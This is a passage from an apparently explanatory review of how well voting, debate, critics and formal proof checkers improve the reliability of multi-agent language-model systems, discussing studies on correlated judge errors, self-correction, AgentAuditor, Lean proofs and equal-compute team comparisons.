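In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations among nine models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In RewardBench, the model picks the better of two chatbot answers.

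Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if judges with the same error patterns voted independently. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others. For the three language datasets, Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed.

| Dataset | φ | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
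| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote's accuracy was 7 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the judges had erred independently, and the best single judge matched or beat the majority on every dataset. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

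Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same company had an average φ of about 0.44 on MNLI, and pairs from different companies had 0.39. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. This is discouraging for designs like the Isotopes AI system, which relies on models from different companies to miss different errors. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised φ to 0.46, perhaps because the reasoning led the models to the same mistakes.

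#### What better counting recovered

A majority vote ignores some useful information, such as which judges are usually right. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, and also the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's typical errors from the pattern of agreement. Neither recovered more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset, even though the accuracy weights came from known answers that a developer wouldn't normally have. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, recovered 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

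Other researchers model the dependence in more detail. *CARE* tries to separate an answer's true quality from preferences the judges share, such as a bias towards long answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that ignoring dependence can lead to confident mistakes, and includes the interactions between judges in the calculation. Methods like these could help if a shared bias leaves a recognisable pattern in the votes, but they can't supply a fact that all the judges lack.

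#### How far to trust the comparison

The best judge has an unfair advantage because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify it. A judge picked at random from the nine would have got 67.5% of the MNLI items right on average, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. So a panel is still a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell which model is best.

Some of the supposed errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but that can't be the main explanation. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and the correlation was highest on RewardBench, which doesn't use those human labels.

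Most of these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may be somewhat less alike. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) used seven judges from different companies, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, to decide whether programs were correct. Their average φ was 0.28, so by Kish's formula the seven were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The task also differed, which may explain the lower correlation instead of the newer models.

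### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable with only three wrong options, but random errors would produce far less.

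The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points more than the average model, so the researchers' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong. But a developer who already had one of the best four models would have lost accuracy by adding the others.

They also point out that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and take this to mean that the group "knows" answers that voting fails to recover. But the figure is no evidence of hidden knowledge, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

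The hardest questions help explain why the models failed together. Two of the ten hardest referred to a government resolution that the researchers hadn't included in the prompt, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for many of the models to have seen in training. The models also tended to choose a concrete answer when the right option was "both" or "none of the above". One question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

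Lacking documents or recent rulings affects any model, whichever company made it. A search tool would address this better than a sixteenth model. To correct the preference for concrete answers, developers would probably have to change the prompt or the training.

Models of similar ability answered most alike. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this holds in general, a developer who wants several very capable voters will have trouble finding ones that fail on different questions.

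### When every reviewer approves

Unanimous agreement is the best possible evidence when voters' errors are independent, but it is weaker when their errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on only about one question in 20 million. If the simulated scores behind their answers have a correlation of 0.2, this rises to one question in 2,000. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to one in 66, and the votes alone would not reveal the mistake.

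The judges on Kohli's panel also tended to make the same mistakes. They all agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that if reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad work than on good work, approval by all nine members of a committee can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by only eight of them.

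An extreme, invented case shows why. Nine reviewers each approve 75% of good drafts and 25% of bad ones. They judge drafts independently, except that 5% of the bad ones contain a mistake that fools everyone. All nine approve 7.5% of the good drafts and 5% of the bad ones, so unanimous approval multiplies the odds that a draft is good by only 1.5. Exactly eight of the nine approve 22.5% of the good drafts but only about three in 100,000 of the bad ones. Eight approvals and one rejection therefore multiply the odds by more than 8,000, because the rejection shows that the draft isn't one of those that fool everyone.

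The ninth reviewer will sometimes spot a mistake that fools the other eight, so the contrast should rarely be this sharp. Kohli's results show the usual pattern, with the panel right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of split ones. Unanimity is normally still a better sign than a split vote, though a much weaker one than it would be if the reviewers made their mistakes independently.

#### How correlated the reviewers were

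Li and Hai estimated the correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models checked factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Half of the maths solutions and 44% of the programs contained a planted error.

In Li and Hai's model, a reviewer's judgment has a part that all reviewers share and a part of its own. The latent correlation, ρ (rho), is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part, so it is on a different scale from φ. Voting averages out the individual parts but not the shared one. For a voter with accuracy p above one half, the error rate of a very large majority is:

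error that remains = Φ(-Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. Among open models from different families, ρ averaged 0.58 on good work and 0.60 on bad. If a correlation of 0.58 applied to voters in the 50-step chain, each right 95% of the time, even an unlimited number of voters would be wrong on about 1.5% of steps, and the chain would succeed about 46% of the time.

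The two averages are almost the same, so these data aren't evidence that unanimous approval is usually a bad sign. The correlations differ more for some pairs of models, and a developer would have to measure them for their own panel and task.

Li and Hai also used their estimates to choose how many approvals to require, depending on whether accepting bad work or rejecting good work was worse. This reduced losses on new items by about 16% compared with a majority vote. About 82% of the improvement came from accounting for how bad each error was, and the rest came from modelling the correlations. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by setting the threshold according to which error is worse, without modelling the correlations.

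### When most samples are wrong

Shared errors limit how much voting can help. Voting makes the result worse on a confusing step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, even if the samples don't influence one another.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, may have seen this effect on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. The open model Qwen3-30B solved 70.0% of the problems alone but 56.7% with a majority vote of five samples. They attribute the drop to difficult problems on which most of the samples were wrong.

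The difference is four problems, 21 against 17, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The explanation also can't easily account for a drop this large. If the model's true average is 70%, a majority vote of five lowers the score most when the model always solves some of the problems and solves each of the others about 28% of the time. Even then, the expected drop is about six points, or two problems. Chance or some difference between the two procedures probably accounts for the rest.

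On Yang and colleagues' three larger tests, voting improved accuracy by 2.8 points for school maths, 2.0 for programming and 0.5 for calling software functions. They explain the small gains in the last two by the many ways of writing a correct program or call, which can split the votes for correct answers. The AIME result suggests that voting can do harm on hard problems, but it isn't strong evidence of how much.

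### When repeated samples err independently

Advocates of voting can reply that this evidence is about a different kind of step. Kohli's judges had to interpret sentences and compare answers, and the Colombian questions tested knowledge of the law. A step in MAKER only requires the model to apply a rule in its prompt to three short lists. The model's mistakes there are mostly slips, which fits with the lack of shared errors in the two test runs over 10,000 steps.

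Li and Hai's results seem to contradict this. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three samples was hardly better than one. But they asked for one-word verdicts and turned reasoning off where they could. That left little room for variation, so a model that misjudged an item once usually did so again.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) helps reconcile the two findings. In one of its datasets, the success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, with an estimated correlation of only 0.0007. Yet majority voting levelled off at 45% accuracy because the samples were concentrated on a few answers. Samples can be independent on any one question and still be strongly correlated across a whole test. When some questions are much harder for a model than others, one wrong sample suggests that the next on the same question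 will be wrong too.

The correlation also depends on the model. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, took repeated samples from two models on the same 190 difficult maths problems. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation (φ) between the errors of different samples was 0.66, and a majority vote of 17 samples was no more accurate than a single sample (63.9% against 64.1%). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reasoning model with about 84% accuracy, φ was 0.13. That puts the limit at nearly eight effective votes, so a single model can sometimes provide more independent votes than Kohli's nine models did.

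The evidence for voting therefore mainly concerns slips, and the evidence against it mainly concerns misconceptions and missing knowledge. In the investment note, voting should work well for copying a clearly labelled figure or calculating a growth rate. It is much less promising for deciding whether 2% growth justifies a second factory, because the voters may all have learned the same conventional view from similar texts and may all be unaware of the same local competitor.

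### Making the checkers differ

Developers can give agents different roles in the hope that they will make different mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' system, a Minimalist looks for the shortest solution, a Skeptic verifies each step and an Explorer tries unusual methods. The researchers report an average correlation of -0.15 between the roles' successes on programming problems, meaning that one role was slightly more likely to solve a problem if another had failed on it.

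This figure is hard to reconcile with another of their results. In 5.5% of the system's correct answers, all three initial proposals had failed and a later stage repaired them, so all three failed on nearly 5% of all problems. Three independent agents that were each right 76% of the time, like the single model, would all fail on only 1.4%. The two results are consistent only if the role prompts made the individual agents less accurate.

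The roles also added little to the final score. The full system solved 84.6% of the problems with them and 83.2% when all the agents shared one prompt and differed only through random sampling. Roles may still be worthwhile, since they are very easy to add. But the correlation was measured among agents that propose solutions, so it doesn't show that critics with different roles would miss different errors.

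A different model can help more if it is good at the questions that divide the panel. In Shu's maths experiment, replacing one of seven GPT-4o-mini votes with a verdict from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on close votes by 24.2 points. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o-mini's verdict lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. The correlation between the two models (φ) was only 0.07 in both cases, so low correlation doesn't make a weak voter useful. The loss shrank to 0.9 points when Shu counted votes for actual answers instead of marking each vote right or wrong.

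The most useful addition may be a signal that doesn't come from a language model. Shu's seven code judges assessed 3,241 programs, and their majority was right on 82.4% of them. In 370 of the majority's 569 errors, at least five of the seven judges had agreed on the wrong verdict. On close votes, Shu replaced one judge on the winning side with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. Accuracy rose to 85.6%, although the change made no measurable difference to the panel's effective votes. Using the test results alone was more accurate still, at 87.6%.

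In one case, the judges voted 4–3 against a correct formula for counting the numbers of a given length that begin or end with 1. One judge had derived its own formula incorrectly. The program gave the right answers in the tests, which reversed the verdict.

This was a favorable trial, because Shu took the tests from the same suite that defined which programs were correct. A partial test could miss a bug but could never reject a correct program. Checks on other kinds of work are rarely so reliable, and they can repeat the voters' mistake if they use the same evidence. A program that searched the heat-pump maker's report for "48,000" would find that number in the table of pumps built and wrongly confirm it as the sales figure. Dividing the firm's sales revenue by its average price would be a better check, because the answer would be close to 40,800 no matter how the voters had read the table.

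## Whether a critic can tell a wrong step from a right one

Advocates of critics assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true for some problems. Nobody has a fast way to split a very large number into its two prime factors, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and check the result.

Some problems are as hard to check as to solve. Checking a long running total, for example, means adding it up again. To judge whether 2% growth justifies a second factory, a critic needs as much knowledge of heat pumps as the agent that wrote the recommendation.

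*TRACE* (2026) cites a theoretical result that a judge with limited time can decide any problem in PSPACE if two players argue opposite sides under formal rules and both play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, because the players' arguments lead to something small enough to check. This guarantee doesn't cover ordinary discussion among language models, which play far from perfectly.

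### Models that review their own answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. All four models they tested were less accurate on both tests than they had been at first.

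Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. This takes very little insight, because each question has five options, and a model that responded to a wrong answer by picking up to two of the others at random would reach about 88%.

When a model is accurate, a critic reviews many more right answers than wrong ones, so it has more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. Each step in the 50-step chain is right 95% of the time. If a review corrects half of the wrong results, accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points. If it also makes 3% of the right results wrong, accuracy falls by 2.85 points, which leaves the step right 94.65% of the time.

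The critic that raised the chain's success rate to 56% wrongly rejected 10% of correct results, far more than 3%. It still helped because the program redid each rejected step from scratch, so a false alarm usually led only to a rerun. A false alarm is much more harmful if the model changes its answer in response to the criticism.

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited from instructions to check their running totals. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied often recovered, but mainly when a failing test exposed the mistake. So newer models can use outside feedback well, but there is less evidence that they can correct their mistakes without it.

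### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

If a model judges its own answers badly, other agents might judge them better. In a typical debate, several agents answer separately, read one another's answers, answer again and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that the vote provides nearly all of the benefit.

Their model gives each agent an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. Suppose that five agents, all copies of one language model, each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that an agent's first draw is right 60% of the time. Each agent draws a ball, announces that answer and puts the ball back. Then every agent adds one ball to its urn for each of the five announced answers, including its own.

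On average, three of the five answers are right. Each urn then holds six right balls out of ten, so the agent's chance of being right is still 60%. If four answers are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible rounds, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Mathematicians call a process a martingale when its expected next value always equals its present one, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

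Voting still helps these agents, since a majority of their first five answers is right 68% of the time. If they vote again after one round of discussion, the majority is right only about 67% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before on average, but the same answers have influenced all five, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The theorem requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it receives answers from. This holds for copies of one model that all receive one another's answers, and Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by tracking a group-wide measure instead. A more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the arguments behind them, so the theorem doesn't apply if agents can tell a good argument from a bad one.

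*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this theorem with one by Hu and colleagues that appears to contradict it. Hu and colleagues treat debate as a way for agents to infer the concept behind a question from one another's answers, and prove that debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions. Neither theorem can show which conditions real models meet.

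#### Votes and debates on seven tests

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate on seven tests, with five agents and two small models.

| Model | Single agent | Best form of debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The agents' average accuracy also stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

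Voting's lead with Qwen came entirely from two tests, one of arithmetic and one of school maths. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and voting averaged 69.1%. With Llama, voting also led on those five. Debate lowered accuracy on the arithmetic test, where five Qwen agents scored 67% after three rounds and a single agent scored 81%.

To see how much a perfect judge could add, Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that found the right answer kept it. Qwen's average rose to about 83%, but this method can't be used in practice because it requires having the right answer in advance. They also tried steering agents towards the majority's answer, which improved debate but still left it slightly below a plain vote, at 76.3%.

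Debate also uses more answers than a vote among the same agents. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of answers, with GPT-3.5 on school maths problems. Three agents debating for two rounds produced nine answers and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote of nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

### How good a critique has to be

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a step that the urn model lacked, which they call private critique. After reading the other agents' arguments, each agent adds some balls based on its own judgment.

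Suppose each agent adds five such balls. If three are for the right answer, the expected chance of being right stays at 60%. If four are, the urn holds on average 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 balls for the right answer out of 15, and the chance rises to 67%. If only two are, it falls to 53%. The critique helps only if it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent did before. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, derive the same condition from a similar model.

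This condition is hard to meet for an agent that is already accurate. On a typical step of the 50-step chain, more than 95% of the critique's support would have to go to the right answer. GPT-4 was right on 95.5% of the maths problems before self-review lowered its accuracy.

According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate can also stop being a martingale if agents report how confident they are, provided that right answers tend to come with more confidence than wrong ones. Right answers then carry more weight on average.

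#### Training models to compare arguments

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the critique. They had a model solve a maths problem several times, then showed it two of its solutions, usually with different answers. They rewarded the model if it then reached the correct answer. In the most successful version, the two solutions gave the model's two most common answers and appeared in random order, so that the model couldn't learn to favour the first.

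With ordinary training, one round of debate among five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.6 points lower than a majority vote on four maths tests. With the new training, the debate scored 4.9 points higher than the vote (61.6% against 56.7%). This is good evidence that models can learn to judge competing arguments, but the debate used ten answers and the vote only five, so a fair test would compare the debate with a vote of ten. When the same trained model voted with 32 answers per question on three of the tests and four on the other, it averaged 65.0%.

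The benefit of debate also fades over successive rounds. Each round's critique changes an agent's belief less than the last because the agent has already taken in more arguments, and agents that have read the same arguments become more alike. In most of the tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined.

Zhao and colleagues compared a vote of 20 answers with a debate among four agents on the same budget. Debate scored 74.8% and voting 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain came from 60 questions about moral judgments, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven tests, debate led by less than one point on average. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, gained almost nothing from debate.

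They divide the effect of debate into three parts. Debate can recover a correct answer that the majority outvoted, find one that nobody had proposed, or replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. Suppose a vote gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a minority has the right answer on another ten. If debate recovers five of those ten, finds one new correct answer and loses four of the 80, the net gain is two questions.

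Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to evidence by showing them arguments with the stated answers removed. The agents favoured the right answer more after reading sound arguments than after reading unsound ones of the same length. This shows that they respond to the content of an argument as well as to the number of agents behind an answer. But an agent that accepted every argument would pass the same test, because sound arguments would move it towards the right answer and unsound ones away from it.

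### Checking the point where two arguments part

A critic has less to judge if it looks only at the point where two lines of reasoning diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system built on this idea.

The program splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and combines steps with similar meanings, producing a tree in which agents share a path for as long as they agree. At each fork, an auditor model reads the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch. It checks facts, arithmetic, logic and unstated assumptions, and chooses a branch. In one example about sharing pizza, the auditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for different sizes of pizza and another that added somebody called Kate to the number of guests.

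Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known answers. They included cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong, so the auditor couldn't succeed just by following the majority. On average, AgentAuditor scored about three points higher than a majority vote.

The table divides their results on school maths problems by whether the majority was right. The last column covers cases where the majority was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer.

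| Method | Correct when the majority was right | Correct when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges the complete solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

This is the best evidence here that judging can be easier than producing. The auditor recovered nearly twice as many outvoted correct answers as a model that started again, and it overturned far fewer correct majority answers. The judge that read complete solutions did badly, so a critic's performance depends heavily on how the question is put to it.

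AgentAuditor needs at least one agent to be right, and it helps less when agents are already accurate. The agents were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain over voting shrank to between 0.4 and 0.7 points on the strongest of them. In the 50-step chain, three independent voters split two to one for a wrong answer on only 0.7% of steps and for the right answer on 13.5%. An auditor that corrected 65% of the wrong majorities would still do more harm than good if it overturned more than about 3.4% of the right ones. Auditing is therefore more promising for hard steps with real disagreement than for easy ones.

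### Three reviewers and an unsolved problem

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a critic was wrong. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) studied critics on an unsolved problem. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find the exact fraction of erasures that a code can tolerate. Mathematicians know a code that works when the adversary erases up to three fifths of all communication, and that no code can work when it erases two thirds.

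The system ran three times, for 186 hours in total, with a different model searching for a proof each time. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every proposed solution, and all three had to approve it. The program counted a missing or unreadable review as a rejection, so a technical fault could not let an unchecked proof through.

Twelve attempts reached the reviewers, and none passed. In ten of them, the Claude reviewer returned either an error or nothing the program could read, so the proof could not be approved whatever the other two reviewers concluded. The records looked exactly like ordinary rejections, and nothing alerted the researchers. There is no sign that any of the twelve proofs was right, but the system could have discarded a correct one in the same way without anyone noticing.

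Requiring unanimity and treating a fault as a refusal each keep out bad work, but together they let one faulty reviewer block everything. Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately from rejections and alerting the operator whenever a reviewer abstains. The program could then also call the reviewer again.

The reviewers that worked disagreed about three proofs that the limit is exactly two thirds. Gemini approved all three, describing one as "mathematically rigorous, complete", but GPT-5.4 rejected them. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert has examined the proofs, so it isn't certain that GPT-5.4 was right. The study also doesn't show that the second reviewer had to be a different model, because Gemini might have rejected the proofs on a second review.

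#### Criticism that lost its context

The system also kept a library of lemmas, small results that later attempts could use. Another model extracted them from both proofs and reviews, and 24 of the 93 lemmas added came from reviews. Every review in the library came from a rejected attempt, so the system was storing parts of refutations as if they were established results.

One stored statement reads, "From the equation p = 1/2 - p/6, it follows that p = 3/7". The algebra is right, but the statement came from a review of a failed proof. The stored version omits this, so a later agent could take 3/7 for an established fact about the problem.

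When agents queried the library, 11.8% of the replies cited at least one lemma from a review. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this misled the agents, which would require running the system again without those lemmas. They propose either extracting nothing from reviews or labelling each result with the argument it was meant to refute. The same risk applies to any chain that saves its critics' comments. For example, a careless summary of the useful comment "Sales were not 48,000" could keep only the number.

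### Withholding an answer and repairing it

A critic can filter results by withholding doubtful ones, or correct them by replacing wrong ones. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a 2026 benchmark, compared six ways of making a model's output more reliable. In that test, voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and didn't recover accuracy.

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 sales figures and gets 950 right. A critic that rejects 80% of wrong results and 10% of right ones would let through 855 right figures and 10 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted figures rises from 95% to 98.8%, but the user loses 95 right figures. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking yield, the share of all records that come out usable, as well as accuracy.

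Filtering can be enough for a database, where a blank is often better than a false entry, but a chain can't skip a step that later steps depend on. With the same critic, each step passes 86.5% of the time, so a 50-step chain that stopped at the first rejection would finish only about once in 1,400 attempts. The chain needs a way to produce another result after a rejection. If the agent has misunderstood the table, somebody has to supply the missing information.

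InfoQ also found that fixed rules were better checkers than paid models, and that no later check could make up for poor initial extraction. It recommends replacing generation with a direct lookup where possible. For example, if the heat-pump maker publishes its sales in a database, a program can copy the figure, so no model has to read the table.

### Proofs that a computer checks

An external check can make even an unreliable agent useful. If an agent gets each step right only 5% of the time, just 19% of the results accepted by the critic from the last example would be right. With a checker that accepts every right result and rejects every wrong one, all accepted results would be right, and the agent would need about 20 attempts per step. The agent's error rate then affects only how many attempts it needs, as long as it can find a right answer at all.

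Lean gives mathematicians a checker very close to this. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that has 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, and is more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics. Lean applies the same rules to every line, whereas no human reviewer could read so much with constant attention, and a model might be swayed by a confident argument.

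The checker wasn't enough by itself. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab helped build. It keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent can choose an open statement and use the others it needs without reading their proofs. If one of those is false, nobody can prove it, and the map continues to show it as unproved.

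Work from the failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine code. Later agents could reuse it safely because Lean had checked it, and because a theorem in Lean includes all its conditions. In Lean, the stray lemma about 3/7 would have had to include the equation p = 1/2 - p/6 as a condition, so it couldn't have lost its context.

#### Whether the theorem is the right one

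Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For instance, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem about a different quantity than they intended. Also, if a statement's conditions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof.

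People therefore still have to read the final statement, the definitions behind it and any unproved assumptions, which Lean can list. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this is quick because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries, takes more care because its statement must define 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families. Even so, the statement is tiny compared with the proof. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant expected the exceptional groups to be easy to define but called it hopeless to ask people to translate such a long proof into Lean. A badly worded intermediate theorem can waste the agents' time but can't make the final theorem false.

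The agents also have to decide which statements are worth trying to prove. In Anthropic's log of the Fermat project, Claude tests a statement about the curve y² + y = x³ + x² - 9x - 15 by substituting x = 5 and y = 9, and finds that both sides equal 90. Such a test can expose a false statement before an agent spends hours trying to prove it, but a statement that passes may still be false.

Few tasks outside mathematics and programming can be written out so completely. In the heat-pump note, a program can check the sales figure and the growth rate, but checking the recommendation still requires a critic that has information about the market that the first agent lacked.

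## Single agents and teams compared at equal compute

Critics and voters use computation that a single agent could have used. In the 50-step chain, three voters at every step make 150 calls. With the same amount of computation, a single agent could reason three times as long at each step, or finish in 50 calls and use the other 100 to look for its mistakes. A test that gives the agent only 50 calls can't show whether the voters did better because there were three of them or because they made three times as many calls.

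When agents talk to one another, the number of calls understates the team's extra compute, because each agent also reads what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, ran a three-round debate among five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The debate took 15 calls per question but used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers, so an equal-compute comparison should use a majority vote of 22 answers.

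Researchers can rarely equalise calls, tokens, money and waiting time at once, so *PACE* proposes a one-sided rule. If a single agent does as well as a team while using fewer resources, the teamwork didn't help. If the team does better, the result counts in its favour only if the single agent had at least as many resources available.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to nine published studies. Teams beat one plain answer from the same model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the baseline combined several separate answers, for example by majority vote. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that used voting or had matched resources. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average may not describe the whole field.

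### 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with independent agents, peers in debate, agents under a coordinator, and a hybrid of the last two. They first posted the study in December 2025 and published the final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing each model in five arrangements on four benchmarks gave 180 configurations. Two coding benchmarks added later gave another 80, with only eight models because Anthropic had withdrawn one of the original nine.

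Every configuration had the same prompts and tools and the same limit on total iterations, so each team member was allowed fewer iterations than the single agent. Kim and colleagues also describe the budgets as matched at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But the systems didn't use equal amounts, and the single agent usually stopped well below the limit. It took 7.2 turns on average, compared with 11.4 for the independent team, 26.1 for the peers, 27.7 for the coordinated team and 44.3 for the hybrid. The study's coordination overheads of 58%, 263%, 285% and 515% come from these counts. The hybrid succeeded about as often as the single agent but had only a fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that it used about five times as many tokens.

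The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Coordinated team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | -50.3% | -70.0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | -1.2% | -11% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | -35% |
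| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 52.2% | -3.1% | -14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | -19.2% | +1.7% |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. All four teams did better than the single agent on that benchmark but worse on PlanCraft, by 39% to 70%. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was -0.3%.

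Kim and colleagues examined the records to see why the two extremes differed. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In the team, a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to a second, although everyone could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. In financial analysis, one agent in a team could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations. A single agent had to study these one at a time and covered too little.

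Each move in PlanCraft depends on earlier ones, as in the 50-step chain, but the teams that lost there split up work that didn't need splitting. Their losses therefore provide little evidence about a critic that checks each move while one agent does the whole job.

The one-sided rule makes the losses in software engineering fairly convincing, since the teams took more turns on average and still did slightly worse. The gain in financial analysis is harder to interpret. A coordinated team took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, so some of its advantage may have come from doing more work. The single agent could have continued but didn't, which suggests that one benefit of a team is that it keeps going. A single agent told to use its whole allowance would have been a better comparison.

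### The threshold of 45%

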